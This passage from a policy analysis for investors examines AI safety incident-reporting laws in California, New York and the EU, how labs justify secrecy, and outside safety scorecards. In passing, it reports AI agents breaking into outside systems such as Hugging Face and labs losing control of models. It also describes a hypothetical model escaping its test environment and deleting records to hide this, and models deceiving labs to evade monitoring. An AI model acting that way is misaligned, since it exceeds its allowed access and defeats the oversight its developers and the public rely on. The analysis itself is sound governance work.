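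Research on compliance is only beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has already copied California's definition of an incident. A New York bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), was introduced in July and sent to a committee. If it passes, each large lab would have to hire an outsider every year to assess whether it had followed its own framework. The outsider would have to publish a summary within 60 days of finishing.

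### Whether the laws serve investors

The best argument for the laws is that they turn a lab's published intentions into commitments that a state can enforce. Before 2026, a lab that ignored its safety framework risked only damage to its reputation. Now California can fine it for that, or for making a materially false statement about whether it followed the framework, unless the statement was an honest and reasonable mistake. Investors in private labs gain the most, since they get dated public documents without negotiating for them.

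The laws also let investors learn more from what a lab doesn't publish, because investors now know that certain information exists. A large lab has to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, so anyone can see when the summary is missing. The Midas Project based its September complaint on this kind of omission.

But the penalties are small. At its forecast 2026 revenue of $35 billion, OpenAI would earn $1 million about every 15 minutes. California's fine alone would not deter a lab that expected to gain a week's sales by skipping a promised test. The EU's maximum fine of 3% is a more serious threat, since it would be about $1 billion on the same revenue. The American fines could still matter indirectly, because a finding that a lab made false safety claims would help shareholders who sued for fraud. Investors cannot sue under SB 53 or the RAISE Act themselves, because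 only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties.

Penalties for breaking a framework may also encourage labs to write vaguer ones. A lab that stops outside testing after five weeks has broken its framework if it promised "at least six weeks of outside testing", but probably not if it promised "appropriate outside testing". Being more precise would therefore increase a lab's legal risk. New York's demand for detail may limit this vagueness, depending on how strictly the state applies it.

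The biggest gap for investors is in incident reporting. Both states set their thresholds by death, injury and catastrophic damage, and both say that a fall in share value does not count as damage. If a model leaked the business secrets of a lab's ten largest customers and half of them left, the lab might lose a tenth of its value without having to report an incident under either law. Labs would have to report larger disasters, but the public would usually hear about those anyway.

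There are good reasons for these thresholds and for keeping the reports confidential. The legislators wanted to protect the public from disasters, and officials who received hundreds of minor reports might overlook the important one. Confidentiality may also make a lab's lawyers more willing to report a borderline case. Because of both restrictions, however, an investor can use the laws to check a lab's more precise promises but not to count its accidents.

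### The example incident under each law

SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York uses the same four:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage) comes true and does harm.
- The lab loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed.
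- A model deceives the lab in order to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This does not count in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Nobody is hurt in the example incident, so the first three don't apply. Whether the fourth applies depends on how the model got out. If it went through a gap that an engineer had left open by mistake, it deceived nobody and the lab has nothing to report. If it deleted records to hide what it was doing, the lab might have to report it, but only if this also showed a higher risk of catastrophe. California would then give the lab 15 days from the Wednesday when it notices the break-in, until the Thursday two weeks later. From January, New York would give it only until the Saturday of that first week.

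The real cases suggest that California reads the definition narrowly. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The example incident is milder, so a lab could reasonably conclude that the law did not require a report.

California and New York both considered wording that might have covered a harmless break-in by a model. California's was in SB 1047, a broader bill that state senator Scott Wiener proposed before he wrote SB 53, and which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's was in the RAISE Act as the state first passed it. Under either bill, a lab would have had 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this showed a higher risk of serious harm. A lab could have argued that a harmless break-in didn't show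 a higher risk, but it would at least have had to consider the question.

The EU offers the best chance of a report. The code gives labs five days to tell the Commission's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, so the lab in the example would have until the following Monday. However, the lab might say that the breach was not serious because it did no lasting damage. It might also point out that the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, although the code expects signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life.

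Investors would not see the EU report either, because the AI Office has to keep such information confidential. On 20 July, OpenAI, which signed the code, linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. If the five-day rule applied, its report was due by 25 July, but outsiders cannot check whether it sent one.

### Small changes that would make the reports usable

The most valuable change would be to add a fifth kind of reportable incident, in which a model gains access to an outside party's computer system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. This wording is narrow enough that labs would not have to report every oddity in their tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three such cases. Even reporting the 80 or more losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI would take a manageable number of short reports.

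Investors would also need to see some of what the labs report. California's form already asks for the date of an incident, a short, plain description and whether the lab was using the model internally. The state could publish those items with the lab's name 60 days after the report, or later if the lab had not yet fixed the weakness, and keep everything else confidential. Anonymous totals are of little use because there are so few leading labs and an investor wants to know which one had the incidents.

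Third, each state could publish a log of the dates on which every lab submitted its internal risk summaries. This would reveal almost nothing sensitive. Investors would not learn what the summaries said, but they would notice if a lab that had reported every three months submitted nothing for nine.

Every model report could begin with the same one-page table. For each danger, the table would list the tests the lab ran, the threshold, the result, the previous model's result, and how long outside testers had access to the model. Labs already have most of these facts. With the tables, an investor could compare four labs in an afternoon.

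The fifth kind of incident and the named reports would need new legislation in both states. The log and the common table might not need it in New York, where the RAISE Act lets the new state office consider further reporting and publication requirements. Investors who want the log and the table can ask the office for them while it is still writing its rules.

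## Testing claims that safety information must stay secret

California and New York let a lab black out parts of what it publishes, and the standard investment contract lets it withhold almost anything it considers confidential. Some of this secrecy protects inventions or keeps attackers out, and some only protects the lab from criticism. An investor cannot read the withheld text, but can often judge whether the lab's reason fits the kind of information it is withholding.

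### What counts as a trade secret

The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) defines a trade secret as almost any business, financial or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and cannot easily find it out. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets much the same test. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

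A method for training a model with half the usual computing power would clearly qualify as a trade secret if the lab restricted who could read it. It is harder to say whether a list of last year's near misses would. Since Congress amended the US definition in 2016, the test has been whether the information is unknown to someone who could make money from it, rather than to the public. A lab could argue that a rival's sales team would pay for its list of near misses. The preamble to the EU's trade secrets directive gives that argument some support, because it treats likely harm to a company's business interests as a sign of commercial value. But the rival would profit by telling customers the truth about the lab, not by copying its work. An investor can therefore reasonably treat the secrecy as a way to avoid embarrassment, even if a court would call the list a trade secret.

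Trade-secret law also restricts the people who might take or leak a secret, not the owner. A lab can share a secret with an investor and generally keep its legal protection if the investor has promised confidentiality. A lab that calls information a trade secret therefore has a good reason to ask for a confidentiality agreement, which major investors have usually signed already, but a weak reason to refuse outright. The EU directive does not override laws that require disclosure, and it protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

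### Security, privilege and embarrassment

A lab may have a good reason to withhold something that is not a trade secret. For example, an unfixed weakness in its safeguards might be very useful to a criminal even if it is of no use to rivals. This is often the most convincing reason for secrecy, but it should no longer apply once the lab has fixed the weakness everywhere.

Legal privilege covers a lab's communications with its lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a lab can withhold its lawyers' memo about a break-in but cannot use privilege to withhold the date it happened. The lawyers have reason to protect the memo, because showing it to an investor could end the privilege and let a victim's lawyers read it too.

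Labs rarely give embarrassment as their reason for keeping safety information secret. Charnock and colleagues treat it as a separate obstacle to disclosure from lost intellectual property and weakened security, and they raise it when discussing how labs use models internally, guard them and govern them. Rounding a figure doesn't remove this obstacle. If only 5% of changes to a lab's training system get human review, any honest summary will look bad.

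### What a rival or an attacker would gain

Each of the six kinds of safety information includes some details worth protecting and others that would do little to help anyone harm the lab.

| Kind of information | Details worth protecting | What someone could do with them | What the lab could usually share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The exact questions in a weapons test, and the prompts that drew out dangerous answers | Repeat the prompts, or train a model to pass the test | Which tests the lab ran, when, and whether the model crossed a threshold |
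| Safeguards and their failures | How filters and monitors work, and tricks that still beat them | Get past them | How many attacks succeeded, how long the testers had, and whether the lab has fixed the faults |
| Security breaches | The way in, until the lab has closed it | Break in again | The number, the dates and the type of data taken |
| Safety incidents and near misses | The method the model used, and any weakness that remains | Copy the attack | The number, the dates, the harm done and whether the lab told those affected |
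| Staff and budget for safety | How the lab divides computing power between projects | Guess what it will release next, and when | Yearly headcount and spending |
| Internal disagreement | Product plans, and the names of those who objected | Learn a launch date, or put pressure on the objectors | Whether anyone objected in writing, and whether the lab went ahead |

The sensitive details are mostly about how something works, while investors mainly need to know whether something happened, how often, and what the lab did next. A lab has the weakest case for keeping secret whether it ran a test it had publicly promised to run. Rivals already know about the promise, so they gain almost nothing from learning that the lab kept it.

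Labs have more reason to keep training methods from rivals than from attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that a general account of how a lab trains a model to behave well seldom reveals a specific weakness, whereas details of its monitors and filters can. Figures on computing power could alert competitors to a new training run long before release, and a visible shift towards automated research might push other labs to speed up their own.

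A lab's lawyers may object that facts that are harmless on their own can reveal sensitive information when combined. For example, a rival that saw every team's headcount each month could work out a good deal about the lab's plans. The lab can largely avoid this by publishing only rounded yearly totals.

Secrecy also has a drawback for labs, some of which have become more secure by showing sensitive material to a few outsiders. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways past unreleased filters at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies then strengthened the filters.

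Labs also tell each other about some dangers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, describes its continuing work on sharing information about the risks of advanced AI. If a lab has already told its competitors about a danger through the forum, it can hardly refuse to tell an investor because competitors might find out.

### Who checks a lab's reasons

The rules differ in what a lab may hold back, and even more in whether anyone checks.

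| Where the lab withholds | Permitted reasons | Who checks | Does the lab have to explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard investment contract | The lab reasonably and in good faith considers the information a trade secret or confidential | Nobody, unless the investor starts a legal dispute | No |
| Exhibits to a stock-market filing | The text is not material, and the company treats it as private | SEC staff, if they choose to ask | Only with a standard statement, unless staff ask for more |
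| Reports under California and New York law | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or another law | Nobody routinely, but the lab must keep the full text for five years | Yes, in the published document, as far as possible |
| Public summaries under the EU code | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | The AI Office, which receives the full documents | Not to the public |

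Before 2019, companies that wanted to keep contract terms out of their filings usually had to send the SEC the full text and explain in detail why investors did not need the missing part, according to the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019). Since then, most companies have simply blacked out the text. They mark the list of exhibits and put a notice on the first page of the exhibit, as Troutman Pepper describes. SEC staff can still ask for the full text and, according to Skadden (2024), question whether the missing part is material and whether the company really treats it as private.

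Rijo found the same notice on every redaction in Anthropic's exhibits, so readers cannot tell why any particular passage is missing. But the SEC does not let companies omit material information from an exhibit, even if they have always kept it confidential. By redacting a passage, Anthropic is therefore in effect stating that it would not matter to a reasonable investor.

State AI laws will help investors test these claims. In New York, a lab will have to describe the character and justification of each redaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California has the same rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the lab must give this explanation only "where possible". A good explanation would be "we removed two paragraphs on how our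 monitor detects stolen passwords". If a lab writes only "confidential business information" beside a missing test result, an investor should ask what a rival could do with the result.

For chemical plants, California goes further by having an official check trade-secret claims. When an owner claims that part of a plant's accident-prevention plan is a trade secret, the City of Petaluma's code requires the local agency to review the claim and separate properly supported secrets from information the public may see. Neither state's AI law requires a similar review of each redaction.

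### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

One lab has tested a secrecy claim in court, over a California law called AB 2013. Since January 2026 the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics such as the data's source, its size and whether it includes personal information. The summary can also be relevant to safety. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), published by CAIDP, a group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best protection against misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a lab has done so without such disclosure.

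xAI sued on 29 December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The next day xAI published a brief summary that, it said, gave away no secrets.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI's argument failed at that stage because the company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". Competitors' compliance probably weakened xAI's argument too. Hattingh,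 writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries.

xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The duty to publish remains in force in the meantime.

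xAI's free-speech argument could matter more to investors than its trade-secret argument. The company says California is unconstitutionally forcing it to speak, and Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that it would win on this point. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although a campaigner it quotes thinks xAI will probably lose. Such a ruling would not stop a lab from promising information in a contract, because the constitutional limit applies to governments.

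Judge Bernal's decision is provisional and does not bind anyone negotiating an investment. Investors can still use its reasoning by asking a lab to identify the specific secret and explain how it differs from what the whole industry knows.

Because staff move between labs, a competitor may well know more about how a lab tests its models than the lab's own shareholders do. xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there. In June 2026 a judge dismissed it, ruling that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*).

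### Evidence that a lab never creates

A lab cannot be required to disclose results from a test it never ran. Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways AI companies could keep evidence of risk from having an effect. They can influence what research happens, control who sees it, shape how far people trust it, and avoid acknowledging the risk.

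The lab in the example incident could do all four. It might choose not to test whether its models try to leave the test environment. After the break-in, it might tell the engineer to discuss the matter only by phone, or copy a lawyer into every message so that the whole file looks privileged. If the news leaked, it could call the evidence preliminary. It could also record the event as a network fault and then report no safety incidents that year, which would be accurate by its own definitions.

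Full access to the lab's files would only partly solve this problem for an investor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even when evidence was available. Lawsuits eventually revealed what the companies knew, but only after devastating damage to public health.

Demanding more disclosure can make the problem worse. Charnock and colleagues repeat a warning from METR that labs under pressure to publish may examine their own practices less closely to avoid having anything unflattering to report. Ezell and Bucknall's seven groups of policy options reflect the same tension. They include limiting confidentiality and requiring companies to run certain experiments, but also expanding legal privileges, which could let a company investigate a danger without creating evidence for people who might sue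 it.

Investors can apply this last idea by contract. They can require the lab to run named tests and keep the records, and ask each year which tests its safety staff proposed but did not get to run.

### Ways to share without publishing

In 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promised to be open about how they carried out their safety commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes the promise, under which they should still give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, the details they cannot publish. The companies did not mention investors, but they accepted that information too sensitive to publish can still be shared with some outsiders.

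Asking for summary figures is the easiest way to test a claim that safety information must stay secret. A lab could report three break-ins, two of them during tests, without saying how any of them happened. But the lab does the counting, and it can narrow the definition of a break-in from one year to the next. The investor should therefore set the definition in writing and ask the lab to restate earlier figures if the definition changes.

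A reading room lets investors read original documents, on paper or on a locked-down computer, without taking copies. They can see the wording of an incident report and notice what it leaves out. But this takes someone who knows what to look for, and a large fund can afford a week of an expert's time when someone with a thousand shares can't. The lab also decides which documents go into the room, so an index of everything it left out, with a reason for each omission, would help.

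For the most sensitive material, the investor can appoint two or three experts who promise not to share details even with their colleagues. Companies planning a merger often do this so that they can compare prices without breaking competition law. In trade-secret cases, European courts may similarly restrict documents to a few people, including at least one from each side and the lawyers. The fund's managers then have to act on advice such as "don't invest" without hearing the full reasons. The experts may also have to avoid working on rival labs for a year or two, which makes good ones harder to find.

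Delay works well for information that becomes less sensitive over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model relates to the lab's public ones, and telling everyone else a little later. A lab could likewise describe a break-in 30 days after fixing the cause. Any such agreement also needs a final deadline, because otherwise a lab that never finished the repair would never have to report. Even a short delay can mean that an investor's funding round closes before the information comes out.

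The lab could also show everything to an independent reviewer that tells investors only its conclusion. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk, so leading labs can evidently do this. Investors would have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and would want to know who paid for the review and what the lab refused to show. A lab may be more open if the reviewer promises to keep the findings confidential, but investors should insist that the promise does not cover the conclusion.

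Shareholders in a listed lab who accept material information in confidence usually cannot trade its shares. Published summary figures avoid this problem because everyone gets them at once.

### Wording a request about the example incident

"Please send us all your safety incident reports" is a bad request, because a careful lab would refuse it too. An investor learns more by asking for facts that would be of almost no use to a rival or an attacker:

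> In the past 24 months, how many times has one of your models entered an outside computer system without permission, including during tests? For each case, please tell us the month it happened, the month you noticed, whether you have fixed the cause, and whether you told the system's owner. Please leave out the method and the names of the model and the owner. If there is any part you cannot answer, please tell us whether the reason is a trade secret, an unfixed weakness, legal privilege or something else, and whether you would answer an independent expert.

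The lab in the example could reply in one line: once, in March, noticed in March, fixed, owner told.

The prices in the lemons example show roughly how much a request's wording matters. If 90% of careful labs and 95% of careless ones would refuse the broad request, a refusal would lower the price only from 85 to 84.60. If 15% of careful labs and 60% of careless ones would refuse the narrow request, a refusal would cut the chance that the lab is careful to 20% and the price to 76. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but an investor could get some idea of them by sending identical wording to several labs.

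The investor's next question depends on the reason the lab gives. If the lab says the number is a trade secret, the investor can ask what a competitor would do differently after learning that it was three. If the lab mentions an unfixed weakness, the investor can ask for a date by which the lab will answer. If the lab claims privilege, the investor can ask for the dates without the legal advice. If the lab also rejects the independent expert, it is much harder to believe that its real concern is rivals or attackers.

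A listed lab might say that it cannot privately answer one shareholder's question about an incident. The investor can then ask it to publish the answer, or raise the question at the annual meeting. Refusing again would be awkward for the lab, because fair-disclosure rules restrict only material information, and its lawyers may already have left the incident out of its filings as immaterial.

The lab might also reply that it doesn't keep count. That may well be true, and it should worry an investor more than an answer of "three" would, since Anthropic found its first cases within a day once it searched its records.

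## Using outside safety scorecards

Few investors have time to question every lab and compare the answers. Several outside groups publish free scorecards that rate labs' safety practice, mainly on public information. An investor first has to work out whether a scorecard measures openness, promises or actual practice, because a lab can be open about careless work, or promise careful work and not do it.

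### Grades for safety practice

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit, works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June from system cards, company policies, benchmark scores, press reports and answers to a 35-question survey. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

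Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control future AI that might match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Since the previous edition, in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The institute had also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use.

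Small differences between these grades mean little. The institute lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its results table but as a C+ in the accompanying text.

The Future of Life Institute's index measures promises and openness as well as safety practice. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. An investor who wants to know how likely a lab is to have an accident may not want either indicator to affect the grade.

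The reviewers' comments are often more useful than their grades. OpenAI got the best score for risk assessment, but the reviewers noted that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff had been using it widely for some time. An investor could ask OpenAI how long staff had been using the model by then and what it had access to.

### Points for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and several other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into building a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it. The team asked companies to report on their own practices and searched public documents for six that did not. Two team members separately scored every indicator, and the companies could then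 respond.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford CRFM, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The fall probably exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the Stanford team made several others stricter. But companies did cooperate less. Of those the team contacted, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

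This index measures openness, much of which has little to do with safety. IBM earned many of its points by disclosing its training data, energy use and costs. An investor can therefore look up the relevant indicators and ignore the total. On the five indicators about risk, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored three, Google one and xAI none. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it.

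### Marks for written promises

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates labs' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI's researchers did the scoring and reviewed each other's work. They read only the frameworks, whereas SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents.

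Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, got 24%, and the median was 18%. The leading labs' scores had changed by at most two percentage points since July 2025. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so labs could improve a good deal without inventing new practices. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after Anthropic had replaced the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, so an investor should look up the current figures.

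These ratings measure what labs promise in writing. Stelling and colleagues point out that they will therefore underrate a lab with good practices but a thin document, and overrate one that ignores its own detailed document. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a system card.

### How weights change the order

The table compares the five labs that appear in all three scorecards. It adds AI Lab Watch (2025), a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that publishes the weight it gives to each category.

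| Lab | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (A = 4) | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI, December 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 2.01 | 41 | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 | 21% | 5% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 14 | 16% | 3% |

All four scorecards rank Anthropic first and xAI last, but they differ on the order in between. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the evidence from SaferAI, and used AI Lab Watch's records of safety research.

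Scorecards disagree partly because they weight categories differently. Suppose Lab A scores 80 on testing, 40 on incident reporting and 60 on governance, while Lab B scores 50, 70 and 60.

| Weights for testing, reporting and governance | Lab A | Lab B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 40 + 10 + 15 = 65 | 25 + 17.5 + 15 = 57.5 | Lab A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 20 + 20 + 15 = 55 | 12.5 + 35 + 15 = 62.5 | Lab B |

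The only change is in how much the scorecard's makers care about testing compared with reporting; the labs themselves have not changed. Governance cannot affect the order because the labs have the same score for it.

Changing the weights can change the ranking with real scores too. AI Lab Watch gave 14% of the total weight to research that helps the whole field and 8% to sharing information about risks. An investor who doesn't care about the research might move its 14% to information sharing. OpenAI would then overtake Google DeepMind, by about 17% to 15%.

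Anthropic's first place in the Future of Life Institute's index depends much less on how the domains are weighted. No other company has a better letter grade in any of the six domains, so Anthropic would stay first unless nearly all the weight went to risk assessment, where OpenAI is slightly ahead.

### What sustainability ratings teach

Investors have had a similar problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the main raters. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A company could therefore look good to one fund and bad to another just because the funds bought different ratings.

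Differences in measurement, where raters judge the same attribute with different indicators, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences in scope, meaning which attributes a rater includes, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights accounted for only 6%.

Adjusting a scorecard's weights may therefore address only the smallest part of the problem. In the example above, suppose a second rater gave Lab A 50 for testing instead of 80, perhaps because it counted only outside tests while the first rater counted all tests. With the original weights, Lab A's total would fall from 65 to 50, and it would rank below Lab B.

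AI safety scorecards can rank the same companies differently. SaferAI rated Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, while the Future of Life Institute's experts graded Google DeepMind's higher, even though they used SaferAI's indicators. Both companies updated their frameworks between the assessments, which may explain some of the difference. But SaferAI also marks down vague phrases such as "if deemed necessary", which Google DeepMind uses more than Meta, while an expert might care more about a framework's technical content.

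Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that a rater's general opinion of a company seems to affect its scores on specific topics. This could easily happen when experts grade well-known labs by name. Yes-or-no questions about whether a company has published something are less prone to this effect.

The reports that California already requires, and that New York will require from January 2027, may not bring the scorecards closer together. Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022), in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, probably because the raters had more material to interpret differently.

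### Labs that write for the graders

Once a scorecard matters to a lab, its staff have a reason to write documents that score well. Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores and invited replies. The companies corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points.

When a company publishes more to please the graders of an openness index, the result is mostly good, because the company has become more open. But trying to score well on a rating of promises might produce only a better-written framework. SaferAI gives more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider", and a lab can change that wording quickly. A firm promise is still somewhat better evidence than it was in 2025, because California can now fine a large lab for breaking it.

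The five Frontier Model Forum members in the transparency index, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

### Who pays for a rating

The history of bond ratings suggests that companies can get higher ratings when they pay the rater. Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, used to earn their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose to the same level.

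Ratings of mortgage securities were much less reliable. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. This was partly because issuers paid the agencies for ratings. The agencies also had little experience of how these new securities behaved in a housing crash, and anyone who rates AI labs has a similar problem.

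The three AI scorecards are not known to charge labs for a grade, and the Future of Life Institute describes its seven experts as volunteers. But the organisations that produce the scorecards have other interests. The institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and it grades companies partly on their stance towards regulation. Elon Musk was one of its early donors, but his lab, xAI, received an F, which suggests that his support did not improve its grade. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework and later ranked it third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this connection.

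Investors who want deeper ratings could pay for them jointly. A rater funded by many investors has less to lose from giving a lab a bad grade than a rater funded by that lab.

### Five checks before relying on a scorecard

| Check | Future of Life Institute | Transparency index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the sources? | Mostly public documents, plus a survey; the institute cannot verify companies' claims | Companies' reports and public documents | Safety frameworks only |
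| Do the graders agree? | Unknown, because individual grades are confidential | Two scorers agreed on 89.4% of scores before discussing them | Reviewers discussed scores until few disagreements remained |
| Who did not answer? | Four of nine companies | 16 of 23 companies sent no report; the team researched six of them and left out ten | No survey, but companies without a framework get no score |
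| Who might influence it? | The institute campaigns for AI regulation | One author joined Google after the team had settled the scores | SaferAI helped one of the rated companies |
| Did past scores anticipate incidents? | No published test | No published test | No published test |

The agreement figure for the transparency index is good, but it looks more impressive than it is because scorers would often agree by chance. Companies initially earned about 31 points out of 100. Two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time, mostly because both gave a zero. The scorers' actual agreement was about three-quarters of the way from that chance level to 100%.

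Outsiders can't do even this calculation for the Future of Life Institute's index. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. The institute also lets each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. It could publish the range of grades without naming the graders.

Missing survey answers can distort the ranking. In 2026, xAI did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition, and fell three places. Meta, which had skipped the previous survey, returned this one and rose two places. But the reviewers also credited Meta with a more detailed framework and criticised xAI over Grok's sexualised images of real people, so an investor cannot tell how much of each move came from the survey.

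### Whether low scores predict incidents

The most important check is whether labs with low scores later have more incidents. Credit-rating agencies have decades of data showing that bonds with low ratings default more often. No one has published a comparable test for an AI scorecard. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge assuming that a better framework is associated with lower risk.

In 2026, labs with higher safety scores did not report fewer break-ins by their models. Days after the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI the top score for risk assessment, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta, ranked first and fourth overall, soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. The lowest-ranked labs reported nothing similar.

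This does not show that high scores are a bad sign. Labs with stronger models and more ambitious hacking tests have more opportunities for this kind of accident, and labs that search their records find more of the accidents that happened. A fair comparison would require knowing how many tests each lab ran and how thoroughly it looked for problems, and outsiders lack that information.

One grade does look better in hindsight. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave xAI an F for current harms, and regulators began investigating Grok's images the next month. But xAI's earlier troubles with Grok were well known, so the grade may have reflected those more than it predicted new ones.

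An investor who relied on scorecards alone would not hear of the example incident in time. None of the three has access to a lab's internal incident records. If the news came out another way, the Future of Life Institute could count it under its new indicator for major incidents, but the institute publishes only twice a year. Checks that use non-public evidence are more likely to find such an incident.

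### Whether investors use scorecards

There is very little public evidence that investors use these scorecards. Wan and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues both hope their work will help investors, among others, but neither group reports seeing it do so. No large fund is known to have made an investment in an AI lab conditional on the lab's score. Funds may consult the scores privately, as they do much other research.

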